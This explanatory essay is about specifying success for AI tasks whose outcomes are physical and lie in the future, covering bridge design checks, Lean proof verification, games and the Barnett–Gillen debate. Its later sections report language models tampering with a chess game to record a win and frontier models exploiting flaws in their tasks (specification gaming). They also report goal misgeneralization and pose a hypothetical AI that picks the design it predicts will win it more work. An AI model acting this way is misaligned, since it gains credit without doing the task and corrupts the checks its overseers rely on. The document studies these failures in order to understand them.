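# Specifying success for AI tasks whose outcomes are physical and lie in the future

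## What makes a task's outcome physical and future-dependent?

A success specification is a statement of what counts as having done a task. Some are easy to apply. A mathematician, for example, can read a proof that an AI system has written and accept or reject it. Others concern events that have not happened yet. Suppose a town asks an AI system to design a steel footbridge that must carry its loads for 50 years. The system can deliver drawings the same afternoon, but whether the bridge meets that requirement depends on how the steel holds up to weather and crowds over the full 50 years.

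The artefact is what the system hands over, in this case the drawings and the design file. The outcome is the state of the world after people have used the artefact, here a bridge carrying walkers over a river from opening day to year 50. Engineers call that period the "design working life". According to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the Eurocodes (the European standards for structural design) define reliability as a structure's ability to fulfil its specified requirements, including its design working life. Building, a British trade magazine, explains the term as the period of intended use with maintenance but no major repair, and gives indicative values of 50 years for building structures and 120 years for infrastructure. If a town classed its footbridge as infrastructure, the outcome would therefore cover the next 120 years. Engineers express the requirement that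 the bridge will not fail as a small permitted probability of failure.

### Testing the drawings, a model or the bridge

The town could test the design in several ways. One is to use an artefact-based criterion, which depends only on the design itself. Such a criterion might require that every steel member connects to another, that no member is longer than the supplier can deliver, and that the steel stays within budget. A clerk could check all of this with the design file and a list of rules, without considering how rivers behave.

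A model-based criterion tests what a stated model predicts will happen if someone builds from the drawings. This requires a world model, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes as a mathematical account of how an AI system affects the outside world. The paper separates the world model from the specification, which defines the acceptable effects. For the footbridge, the world model would include the equations for calculating stresses and sag from loads and steel sections, along with assumptions about crowds, wind and rust, while the specification would set the limits on stress and sag.

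Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Building*, put such a test inside PE-Loop, an AI agent that designs buildings. A language model proposes changes to the design, and a structural simulation decides whether to accept the result. For each constraint the simulation calculates a quantity q, such as how far the building sways, and the building code supplies a limit. The margin is then

margin = s × (limit − q) / |limit|

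where s is +1 if the limit is a maximum and −1 if it is a minimum. A design passes only if its worst margin is zero or above. Some invented figures for the footbridge show how this works. If the limit on sag at midspan is 120 mm and the model gives 90 mm, the margin is 0.25. If the deck's lowest natural frequency must be at least 3 Hz, so that walkers do not set it bouncing, and the model gives 2.7 Hz, the margin is −0.1. The design fails, however good the first number looks.

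An outcome-based criterion tests what happens once the bridge exists. The full test takes 50 years, though parts of it come sooner. On opening day, engineers can load the deck with water tanks and measure the sag. A proxy is something measurable now that people use in place of the outcome. The load test measures the outcome for opening day and is a proxy for the remaining years. A clean rule check or a good simulated margin also becomes a proxy as soon as the town uses it that way. For someone playing a bridge-building video game, a successful simulated crossing is the outcome itself, not a proxy.

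One such game shows how far two of these criteria can diverge. *PolyBridgeBench* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on 189 levels of Poly Bridge. A rule checker first rejected designs with faults such as over-long members, isolated nodes or members in forbidden regions. Designs that passed then ran in the game's physics simulation, where every vehicle had to cross within 12 seconds. With up to three attempts per level and a relaxed limit on material cost, Qwen3-VL-Plus produced a legal bridge on 92.1% of levels and a working one on 12.2%. Claude Sonnet 5's figures were 97.9% and 81.5%. Passing the rule check was therefore a fair proxy for whether Claude Sonnet 5's designs worked, but close to worthless for Qwen3-VL-Plus's. These results don't establish how closely a simulated crossing matches a real one.

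### Formal or physical, now or later

The footbridge differs from a proof in two independent ways. A task is formal if stated rules define success so that no measurement of the world could change the verdict. It is physical if success depends on the state or behavior of some piece of matter. Whether formal or physical, a task is settled now if the facts that decide it already exist when the system hands over its work, and settled later if they do not.

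| | Settled now | Settled later |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal** | A proof: each step follows from the rules or it does not | A chess game: the rules define checkmate, but the moves are still to come |
| **Physical** | The composition of a steel sample: the carbon is already in it | The footbridge: its 50 years have not happened |

An outcome can be settled before anyone knows it. A referee may need months to check a long proof, and a laboratory may need a week to measure the carbon in a sample, but in both cases the answer is already fixed, and more effort or a better instrument would reveal it sooner. The state of the footbridge in year 30 is not yet settled, so no instrument can measure it now.

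The two cells on the right also differ. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, describe winning at chess as a combination of legal moves and a description of checkmate. A player does not know what the opponent will do, but the rules will not turn out to be wrong. In a physical task, the model used to predict the outcome might be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare a video game player with an agent in the real world. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, and a clever enough player could hold all of it in mind. A real agent is part of its environment and smaller than it, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of the whole. Their subject is the agent, but any simulation the town uses to judge its bridge is also incomplete, since it leaves out most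 of the river and most of the welds. So the town faces possible errors in the model as well as uncertainty about the weather.

A task's place in the table depends on how people state it. If the town asks only for drawings that pass a named calculation with named loads, it has set a formal task whose outcome can be settled now. In 2024, Barnett, Gillen and a critic debated whether an engineering goal has to mention the future.

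### Requirement, check, training signal and learned goal

People use the word "goal" for at least four things, each of which can differ from the others. The requirement is what people want from a bridge, for example. The check is the test they apply to a finished design. The training signal is the score developers use to train an AI system. The learned goal is what the trained system steers towards.

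A town might require a bridge that people can cross safely until about 2076, at a price it can afford, and check the design by simulating crowd and wind loads. The simulation could pass a bridge whose joints collect salty water where no inspector can reach them, because nobody included corrosion in the model.

Part of this gap arises before any calculation, when people specify less than they want. In *LMBuild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 AI systems to construct objects such as a wheelchair in a 3D environment from a label and a reference picture. Most frontier closed models were near-perfect on structural soundness but had more trouble including all the functional parts, making the joints move correctly and producing something that operated in simulation. Results improved on all three when the prompt spelled out the desired attributes and functions. A check can also leave out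 cost. When Zhao and colleagues enforced a strict material budget, the success rate of Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, the best model under the relaxed budget, fell from 84.7% to 24.9%.

Two serious checks of the same requirement can disagree. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its language model, 91.28% of PE-Loop's answers passed the simulation that had guided the search. Jiang and colleagues then tested the designs against recorded earthquakes and wind series that the agent had never designed against, and 60.77% passed for earthquakes and 70.00% for wind. Only 35.64% passed every check, including a rule on buildable proportions, but this figure is somewhat harsh because the tested version of the agent did not enforce that rule during the search. When they let a language model decide which designs to accept, with all else unchanged, 58.43% of the accepted designs violated the code limits according to the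 physics engine's calculations. All of these tests are simulations, so they compare one model-based criterion with another.

The check and the training signal are easier to confuse, because one simulator can supply both. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025) uses physical feedback from the building game Besiege in two ways. In one, an AI agent receives the feedback while it works on a machine, and the underlying language model stays as it was. In the other, the simulator's scores change the model itself, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, through fine-tuning. The score is

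R = valid × P

where "valid" is 1 for a machine that meets the validity constraints and 0 otherwise, and P measures performance. For a vehicle, P is the distance travelled in the target direction. For a throwing machine it depends on how far and how high the boulder goes, with added constraints that penalise machines which roll or carry the boulder. Without them, a machine could gain distance without throwing anything.

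A developer who trains a system to design footbridges faces the same kind of choice. A pass-or-fail result gives the system little to learn from, so the developer might score designs by load carried per kilogram of steel. That score keeps rising as the members get thinner, well past the point where the town would prefer a heavier bridge that could safely lose some metal to rust. The town's check may still be pass or fail. If the town instead asks a general-purpose language model for a design, that model may never have had a training signal about bridges.

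The last gap is between the training signal and the learned goal. Training favours behaviour that scores well on the training cases, and more than one goal may fit the same scores. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. The agent instead learns to go to the end of the level, which has nearly the same result during training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, call this goal misgeneralization: the system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its designers did not intend, even though the training signal was correct. Under their definition, a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it amounts to doing that task well, whether or not anything inside the system represents the goal.

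In one of their experiments, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following, although it could observe its own negative rewards. Another experiment is more relevant to long horizons. Agents in a grid game gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught them. Shields protected them from monsters but earned no points. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in 200-step tests after the monsters were gone, so they gathered fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

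In the footbridge example, suppose the developer can score 50-year performance perfectly, but every training brief is for a dry inland site where steel hardly rusts. A system that has learned to make bridges strong when new will get the same marks as one that has learned to make them stay strong. On a seafront, the two systems would design different bridges. Adding a few coastal briefs might tell them apart, but scoring inland bridges more precisely would not.

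Whoever trains or evaluates an AI system on such a task must give a score long before the bridge has stood for 50 years, so the score has to come from a proxy. Barnett and Gillen see a further problem with tasks they call outcome-oriented, where people can describe the result they want but not the steps that lead to it. They argue that a system able to do very hard tasks of this kind will choose its actions to bring about particular future states of the world. They have in mind projects on the scale of curing cancer, which are much larger than building a footbridge.

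## Do proofs and games define success without reference to the world?

Proofs and games very nearly define success without reference to the world. People can write down what counts as a proof or a win before an AI system starts work, and a computer can apply the definition without measuring anything outside itself. The definitions can still be wrong, most often because someone made a mistake when turning a question in ordinary language into symbols.

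### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. A task in Lean starts with a fixed statement to prove. The AI system supplies a candidate proof, and the kernel, a small program at Lean's core, accepts or rejects it.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give a one-line example. The statement is

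∀ P Q, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P

which means that, for any two claims P and Q, if "P and Q" is true then so is "Q and P". Lean treats a statement as a type, much as a programmer treats "whole number" as a type, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of P ∧ Q is a pair, with a proof of P followed by a proof of Q. To prove the whole statement, someone has to supply a function that takes such a pair and returns the two items in the opposite order:

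fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩

Here hp is the proof of P and hq is the proof of Q. The function returns a pair whose first item proves Q and whose second proves P, so the kernel computes its type as Q ∧ P. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the author had written ⟨hp, hq⟩ instead, the pair would have the type P ∧ Q, and the kernel would reject it.

Longer proofs work the same way. People and AI systems usually build them with tactics, which are small programs that break the current goal into simpler ones. A clumsy or buggy tactic does no harm, because the kernel checks the finished proof. The word "sorry" stands in for any missing part of a proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean, counts a solution as correct only if the kernel accepts it with no "sorry" left and no axioms beyond Lean's three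 standard ones.

The kernel does not use information about who wrote the proof or when, so it would give the same result in 2076 if the definitions stayed the same. Most work in Lean relies on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems, and revisions to it can change what an old statement means. The maintainers of the collection therefore publish frozen snapshots, each tied to particular versions of Lean and Mathlib. With the versions fixed, Lean's criterion is purely artefact-based.

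Some well-formed questions have no answer under this criterion. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of language models on conjectures about integer sequences, points out that a conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms. In that case nobody could prove either the conjecture or its negation, and the task would have no solution.

### How the rules score a game

A move in a game is good or bad because of what can follow it. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces one or two counters can win at once. A player who faces three can't force a win, because either move leaves the opponent with one or two. With four counters, the right move is therefore to take one and leave three. Anyone can work this out before the game starts, because the rules determine every possible move.

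Chess has the same structure. The rules alone determine whether a move wins against the best possible defence, even though there are far too many positions for anyone to work through. The rules also determine the result of every game that two actual players could play.

Developers can get a training signal directly from those rules. In self-play, a program plays both sides of a game, and the rules determine the final score, such as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training procedure then adjusts the program so that its estimate of each position moves closer to the result that followed, and the adjusted program plays itself again. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned to play Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level by self-play. The rules that scored its training games also defined winning, so nobody had to grade its moves or devise a proxy for success.

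AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, applies this approach to Lean. Each attempt ends when Lean verifies a complete proof or the computing budget runs out, and each tactic subtracts one point. If a proof splits into two parts that need three and five more tactics, the score from that point is −5, counting only the longer part, rather than −8. They chose this scoring because it encourages the system to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. Lean's kernel accepts any valid proof, however long or lopsided. So even here the training signal differs a little from the check, although an attempt must pass the check to count as a proof.

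Mathematics also has no single starting point like the opening position in chess, from which self-play leads to all the other positions. To get enough starting points, Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into around 80 million Lean statements. Some of the translations no doubt missed the meaning of the original. That did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the system can try to prove or disprove. A mistranslation matters much more when a mathematician wants the answer to a particular question.

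### When the formal statement is the wrong one

Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses the question a mathematician intended. *Formal Conjectures* has so far corrected 291 statements that did not express the intended problem. In 140 cases, the translation misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a hypothesis. In another 103, the translator overlooked how Lean defines some basic object.

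Many of these slips are tiny. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and subtraction on them never goes below 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. Division rounds down. If someone asks for the value of 1 / 2 * 2 without fixing the type of number, a system can answer 0, using natural numbers, or 1, using fractions, and Lean will accept either. In another case, a definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. Lean gives x² + x + 1 coefficients for x³, x⁴ and every higher power, all equal to 0, which is even. No polynomial could meet the definition until someone restricted it to coefficients up to the polynomial's degree.

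Other errors come from conventions that specialists leave unstated. One of the mathematician Ben Green's problems concerns sets of whole numbers up to N. It implicitly applies only to sufficiently large N, but the first formal version covered every N from 1 upwards.

The original question can be faulty too. Erdős Problem 728, from the long list of questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, concerns whole numbers for which

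a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!

and asks how large the gap a + b − n can be. Without further restrictions the question has a trivial answer. If a = n, the gap equals b, and both sides become n! · b!, so the condition holds however large b is. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, explains a proof of a version that excludes such cases by requiring a and b to lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, for a fixed ε between 0 and 1/2. For any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, the proof shows that infinitely many choices of a, b and n meet the condition with a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

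Kevin Barreto obtained the proof in Lean using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof system from Harmonic. According to Sothanaphan, people regard this as the first Erdős problem that an AI system fully resolved autonomously. Lean can confirm that the proof establishes this version of the problem, but not that Erdős intended this version.

A formal version of a question can also miss what makes the question hard. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, rejected a version of Vaught's conjecture, a question in logic about how many different countable structures can satisfy the same set of axioms. The rejected version follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute.

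Such errors can survive review. When the maintainers of Google DeepMind's collection re-examined 100 statements they had already released for comparing AI systems, they found at least 14 unfaithful to their sources. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals. Four were impossible to prove as written. Only three were weaker than intended, so that a system could get credit for proving too little. Errors at this rate barely affect a comparison between systems, but a single one is enough to invalidate a claimed discovery, so the maintainers inspect by hand any proof that appears to settle an open conjecture.

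An error in a formal statement is sometimes harmless by luck. The formal version of Erdős Problem 124 contained an unintended hypothesis, but the proof Boris Alexeev obtained using Aristotle did not need it. AI systems also help to find such errors, because an extremely easy proof is a good sign that the problem was stated wrongly. The maintainers regularly run automated provers across the whole collection, and most of what they find in the resulting proofs and disproofs is badly written statements.

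This kind of risk also depends on the subject. According to *OEIS Open*, it is relatively low for conjectures about integer sequences, because they use only integers and elementary operations rather than objects built on long chains of definitions. A formal statement about a footbridge would need definitions of steel, loads and weather.

One safeguard is to fix the statement before anyone attempts a proof. AlphaProof Nexus, a later Google DeepMind system that combines a language model with AlphaProof, works on files with marked editable regions. According to *h1* (2026), the system can write the proof and sometimes fill in a value, such as whether the conjecture is true, but the rest of the statement stays fixed.

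### What AI systems have proved

AlphaProof's best-known result comes from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof proved three of them, including the hardest that year, with two to three days of extra training on each. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. On a set of earlier non-geometry IMO problems, AlphaProof proved 33.2% with two minutes of computing per problem on one specialised chip, and 58.3% with an average of 500 chip-days per problem.

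A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 out of 42, a gold-medal result, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts. OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and former medallists graded them. *Aristotle* (2025) reports gold-medal-level performance on the same problems with proofs in Lean. Prose proofs take more work to check than Lean proofs. When OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

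AI systems now work on unanswered questions, but a count of "solved" problems can mislead. Erdős Problem 397 was officially open until GPT-5.2 Pro's proof drew attention to it, but the problem had already appeared on a 2012 selection test for China's IMO team. In another project, researchers used an AI system to screen 700 Erdős problems listed as open, and 13 led to results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include answers already in the literature and nobody had independently established that all 700 were open.

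A frozen list of 100 open statements from *Formal Conjectures* gives a cleaner record. Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus solved none of them in early runs on a modest budget. The maintainers have since reclassified 17 as solved. Of those, 13 have a formal proof, one follows from another new result, and three had already been settled in published work. Some of the new proofs came from people working with or without AI systems, so the list measures progress on the problems rather than the ability of any one system.

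The collection has also served as a reference for much larger claims. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a force acts on the fluid. The theorem is about the equations, not any real fluid. OpenAI's Lean version used the statement already in the collection, with changes only to matters such as notation. Other people had written that statement beforehand, so OpenAI could not have shaped it to fit the proof.

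On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Dividing 722 by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate. Several manuscripts can concern one result, and OpenAI published those it judged significant enough, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes.

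Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the manuscripts' main results have a Lean version. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and promised to fix any that were found. The article also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. If a result has a complete Lean proof, outside mathematicians mainly need to check that the formal statement matches the claim. Otherwise they have to check the argument itself, which could take a long time with hundreds of manuscripts.

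AI systems may take over part of this work, since they can also translate existing proofs into Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Gauss, a system from Math, Inc., wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the sphere-packing proofs that earned a Fields Medal.

### Correct, but new or interesting?

A correct theorem can still be worthless. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest number with some property. A system could answer "the smallest number with that property" and, if such a number exists, prove that the answer is correct. Lean would accept the proof, but a mathematician would learn almost nothing from it. *Formal Conjectures* leaves it to mathematicians, or to AI systems with enough mathematical understanding, to decide whether an answer is meaningful.

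Novelty depends on what other people have published. In 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and computer science and said each resolved or substantially advanced a long-standing problem. Scientific American reported that experts found that two of the most exciting results contained ideas from the recent literature without proper citation. The complaint concerns credit and novelty, and both proofs could be entirely correct.

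A thorough search can establish today whether a theorem is new, but the theorem's importance depends partly on what mathematicians go on to do with it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted about its October release described publication as the start of a process, because people need time to understand the results and fit them into existing knowledge. Hubert and colleagues regard giving AI systems a sense of mathematical taste or beauty as an open research question. A request to an AI system for "an important theorem" therefore refers to the future, unlike a request for "a proof of this statement".

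### The computer that keeps the score

Whether the kernel accepts a proof is a mathematical fact about the proof. An "accepted" message on a screen is a physical event that is normally good evidence of that fact. The message can be wrong if the kernel has a bug or if a submission changes the definitions around a statement so that the kernel checks something else. The Lean collection's maintainers guard against such changes with separate checking tools and also inspect new solutions by hand.

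Games have the same weakness. The rules of chess define checkmate, but a computer has to store the position and record who won. A conventional chess program can only choose moves, so it cannot directly alter the record. A language model that can run commands on the same computer may be able to. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI systems, reported in 2025 that some language models it had asked to win at chess interfered with the game instead of winning by legal play. This is not a win under the rules of chess, but the computer running the game could still record it as one.

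Researchers call it specification gaming when a system does well on a task as stated or measured, but in a way its designers did not intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found it in models from all the frontier AI companies. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which developers reward a model for reaching good answers after long chains of thought, increased it substantially. Models also exploited flaws more often when they put more reasoning effort into a task. Standard countermeasures applied at the time of use did not fully remove the problem. The researchers had no access to the companies' training environments, so they could not tell how much of the behaviour came from exploits that training had rewarded. In most of their test environments, at least one model rarely exploited flaws, which suggests that the tasks did not force models to cheat.

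The definition of a win or a proof does not refer to the world, but a developer who uses it to train or test an AI system also relies on a working computer and on limits to what the system can affect. The developer can guard against failures of both by isolating the checker and rerunning it on another machine, and neither step requires a forecast. It is a separate question whether training on such closed tasks can still produce a system with goals about the world.

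### Software lies in between

Suppose the town with the footbridge orders a program that reads sensors on the deck and sends a warning when the sag exceeds 120 mm. A tester can check that it sends no warning for a reading of 90 mm and sends one for 130 mm. These tests take seconds, but they show only how the program behaves on those two readings. A program that merely stored the expected answers for 90 and 130 mm would pass, and could still fail at 121 mm.

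A formal proof can show that the warning program follows its specification for every possible reading. Programmers have used proof assistants on important software, including CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into instructions for a processor. As with a theorem, the specification could still be wrong, for instance if it is written for millimetres and the sensors report centimetres.

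How much a proof leaves open depends on what the town wants from the software. If it only wants a program that compresses inspection photographs and restores them exactly, a proof can cover nearly everything that matters. If it wants warnings that keep people safe, success also depends on whether the sensors survive the winter, whether someone reads the messages and whether the program still runs after other people update the system around it. A tester can simulate a failed sensor or an unanswered message today, but can't find out whether the town will still employ someone to answer messages in 2050.

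## Must the goal of an engineering task refer to the future?

An engineering goal does not have to mention what will actually happen. A town can ask for a footbridge that would hold under certain loads, and whether the finished bridge meets that description depends only on the bridge as it is on the day it opens. But choosing the loads requires judging what the next 50 years will bring. For some scientific tasks, such as curing a cancer, nobody yet knows how to write an adequate description of this kind.

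### The case that it must

Barnett and Gillen start from what people know when they set a task. In their example, someone who wants a cake can give the cook exact instructions, so that the task is mostly to follow them, or can ask for a cake and leave the cook to work out the steps. The second request is more outcome-oriented, because the result alone defines success. For a task like curing cancer, nobody knows the steps, so people can only specify what would count as a cure.

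They also argue that large projects run into obstacles nobody listed beforehand. The designer of a fusion rocket, for instance, has to test a supplier's steel and renegotiate or switch suppliers if it is poor. A written procedure could cover bad steel but not every problem of that sort. An improvised response is good if it still leads to the desired result.

Neither point is enough to show that success must lie in the physical future. Their own list of comparably large projects includes the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody could have written out the steps of that proof in advance, and the mathematicians who worked on it met many unforeseen obstacles, but other mathematicians could judge the finished proof by reading it. When people don't know the steps, they have to describe the product instead. They also have to describe what happens after the product changes hands only if nobody can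 recognise a good product without considering what it will do.

Gillen argued for that extra premise in reply to a critic in the comments under the report. He asked how an AI system could define a good fusion rocket design except as one that works when someone builds it, and how it would know to reject a design whose metal will be too weak in the shape the rocket needs. In his view, some of the rocket's effects on the future define the solution, including that it doesn't explode. He accepted chess and formal theorem-proving as exceptions, because people can easily define success in them without facts about the future.

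In an earlier reply to the same critic, Barnett made two points about research in general. First, designing a fusion rocket would involve contact with the real world, because nobody has simulations good enough to do it without experiments. Second, people judge the "scientific value" of a document by reading it and asking whether it helps them with what they are trying to do. That value isn't a mathematical object that a computer can calculate from the document.

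### A design chosen on general principles

The critic distinguished between building a fusion rocket and designing one. Building the rocket requires a system to bring about events in the world, whereas a system could design it from general principles, and its developers could score the designs without considering what anyone later does with them. The critic agreed that a design for a fusion reactor tends to lead to a reactor. But if nobody rewarded the system for what happened after it delivered a design, those effects would not influence which designs it learned to produce.

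The critic also conceded that a system that automated all of science would have to run experiments, and so achieve things in the real world. But the critic thought an assistant that only supplied theory could still be very useful.

General principles have sometimes taken engineers a long way. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. His equation for the speed that a rocket gains is

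Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

where v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ is its mass without. Some rough modern figures show why the choice of fuel mattered so much. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 km/s. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of around 4.4 km/s, so, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity on the way up, the fuelled rocket must weigh about 13 times as much as the empty one. With gunpowder, at around 1 km/s, it would have to weigh about 73,000 times as much. Tsiolkovsky could rule out gunpowder without launching anything. Epoch AI also credits Arthur C. Clarke with being about 19 years ahead on the idea of relaying radio around the world with three satellites in fixed positions above the equator.

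These successes show that a kind of machine is possible, which is much less than showing that a particular machine will work. Nobody could use Tsiolkovsky's equation to predict whether a given fuel pump would seize or a given weld would crack. Another commenter in the 2024 exchange made the similar point that "design a fusion rocket" can describe jobs of very different difficulty. A hard version requires instructions good enough for a team of moderately competent engineers to launch successfully on their first attempt. To meet that standard, a designer has to consider the mistakes such a team is likely to make.

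### A rocket in a hypothetical world

Gillen then suggested what he called a kind of loophole. A system could define a good rocket as one that works in a hypothetical world where imaginary people build it from the system's design. This definition would not refer to the real future. Gillen asked if this was what the critic had in mind, and the critic answered "more or less, yes", at least for engineering.

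For the footbridge, the hypothetical world might contain a river, crowds and builders, with the floods, crowd sizes and size of the builders' errors all specified. The system would look for drawings from which those builders would produce a bridge that lasts 50 simulated years. This is a model-based criterion, but an engineer normally runs a simulation to learn about the real bridge. Under Gillen's suggestion, the system's task, like that of a player of a bridge-building game, concerns only the simulated bridge.

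Gillen and the critic both saw difficulties. Gillen's hypothetical world has to resemble the real one closely enough to define the task, but not so closely that a system with bad goals inside it would also act coherently outside it. The critic thought a detailed simulation could come too close. For example, if it included the political risk of people blocking a reactor's construction, a system that found ways around the simulated opponents would also be finding ways around real ones.

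Gillen also described the resulting system as a little detached from reality. It could not learn anything, and its designers would have built its world model so that it couldn't consider new obstacles. If real steel turned out to be more brittle than the hypothetical steel, the system's definition of success would not reflect the difference. Developers could update the hypothetical world whenever someone measured real steel, but each update would bring it closer to the real one. In a comment on another proposal, which used a fusion power plant as its example, Gillen raised the related problem that a goal written in terms of a world model has to keep its meaning when the model changes. Mathematicians can freeze a version of Mathlib, but an engineer who froze the model of steel would have to ignore new measurements.

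The two also disagreed about whether a solution that ignores the real future would be simpler for a system to learn.

### Three ways to refer to the future

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "refer". A goal can refer to the future through what the requirement means, what the check measures, or what causes a design to be chosen.

The requirement "a bridge that people can cross safely until 2076" is about the future, unlike "drawings that pass this calculation", because events up to 2076 will determine whether the bridge requirement is met.

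No check the town carries out this year can measure the bridge's condition in 2076. Engineers treat simulations and load tests as evidence about later years because they trust the model and know how similar bridges have aged.

Predictions of future events can cause someone to choose a design today, but the events themselves can't. The critic's test for a directly dangerous system, which Gillen accepted, was whether it gives an output because of the output's future effects. Taken literally, this has to mean the effects the system predicts. Past events can also influence the choice. If developers score a system on how earlier bridges fared, those results will shape its later designs, whether or not it makes forecasts itself.

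One of these three can involve the future when another does not. Suppose the town requires 50 years of service, and a clerk picks a standard bridge from a catalogue because it is the right length. The requirement is about the future, but the clerk never thinks about the future. Or suppose the town asks only for drawings that pass a named calculation, and an AI system finds ten that do. It might hand over the one it predicts will lead the town to give it more work. The system's choice then depends on a forecast, although the requirement doesn't mention the future.

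Gillen's rocket argument is mainly about what it means for a rocket design to be good, which is that the rocket works when built. The critic's reply is mainly about what causes the system to choose a design, so they could both be right. To draw a conclusion about how the system chooses, Gillen must also claim that it can't find a working rocket without predicting how the rocket would behave. This is very plausible, since nobody has a catalogue of fusion rockets. But predicting how a rocket would behave if someone built it is a narrower job than predicting everything that will follow from handing over the drawings, which involves not only metal and fuel but also who reads the drawings, who pays for the rocket and who tries to stop it.

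### What the bridge would do

A specification can ask for the narrower prediction directly. For a finished bridge it would read:

for every load on the list, if the bridge had to carry that load, it would stay within its limits.

Philosophers call a property of this kind a disposition. An object can have a disposition without ever showing it. For example, a glass can be fragile even if it never breaks.

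Two cases show how this differs from judging a bridge by its actual outcome. In one, the town gets an excellent footbridge and an army blows it up in year 12. In the other, the designer leaves out some of the bracing, so that a full crowd would bring the deck down. But the town shrinks, no more than a dozen people ever cross at once, and in year 50 a contractor dismantles the bridge undamaged. Judged by outcome, the sound bridge fails and the defective one passes. Judged by disposition, each bridge gets the verdict an engineer would give, provided that the list includes full crowds but not bombs.

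An actual outcome therefore depends on both the quality of the design and the conditions the bridge happens to face. Building many bridges from the same drawings would average out only some of the luck, since a war could destroy dozens of them at once, or a whole region could lose its population. Outcomes still matter to the town, because if a war destroys its bridge, people can't cross the river, however good the design was.

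*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. One score rates how well the agent handled each part of the task, whether or not it succeeded. A separate yes-or-no judgement asks whether a reasonable user, looking at the final state, would consider the task done. An agent that tries to book a table could do everything well and still fail because the restaurant is full. The comparison with the bridge is only partial, because the first score rates the agent's conduct, while soundness is a property of the bridge itself, which a careless designer can achieve by luck.

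The word "would" in the specification needs some care. In *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), the philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is dead. Similarly, a footbridge could have a deck that is too weak for a crowd, but with sensors that tighten steel cables inside it as soon as a crowd steps on. As long as the power stays on, the bridge would hold, so it meets the specification as written.

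David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), dealt with Martin's wire by asking what an object would do if it kept its relevant intrinsic properties long enough to respond. A deck that kept its slack cables would collapse, so the deck by itself is not strong. The town can still accept the arrangement if it counts the sensors, motors and power supply as parts of the bridge and requires them to work too.

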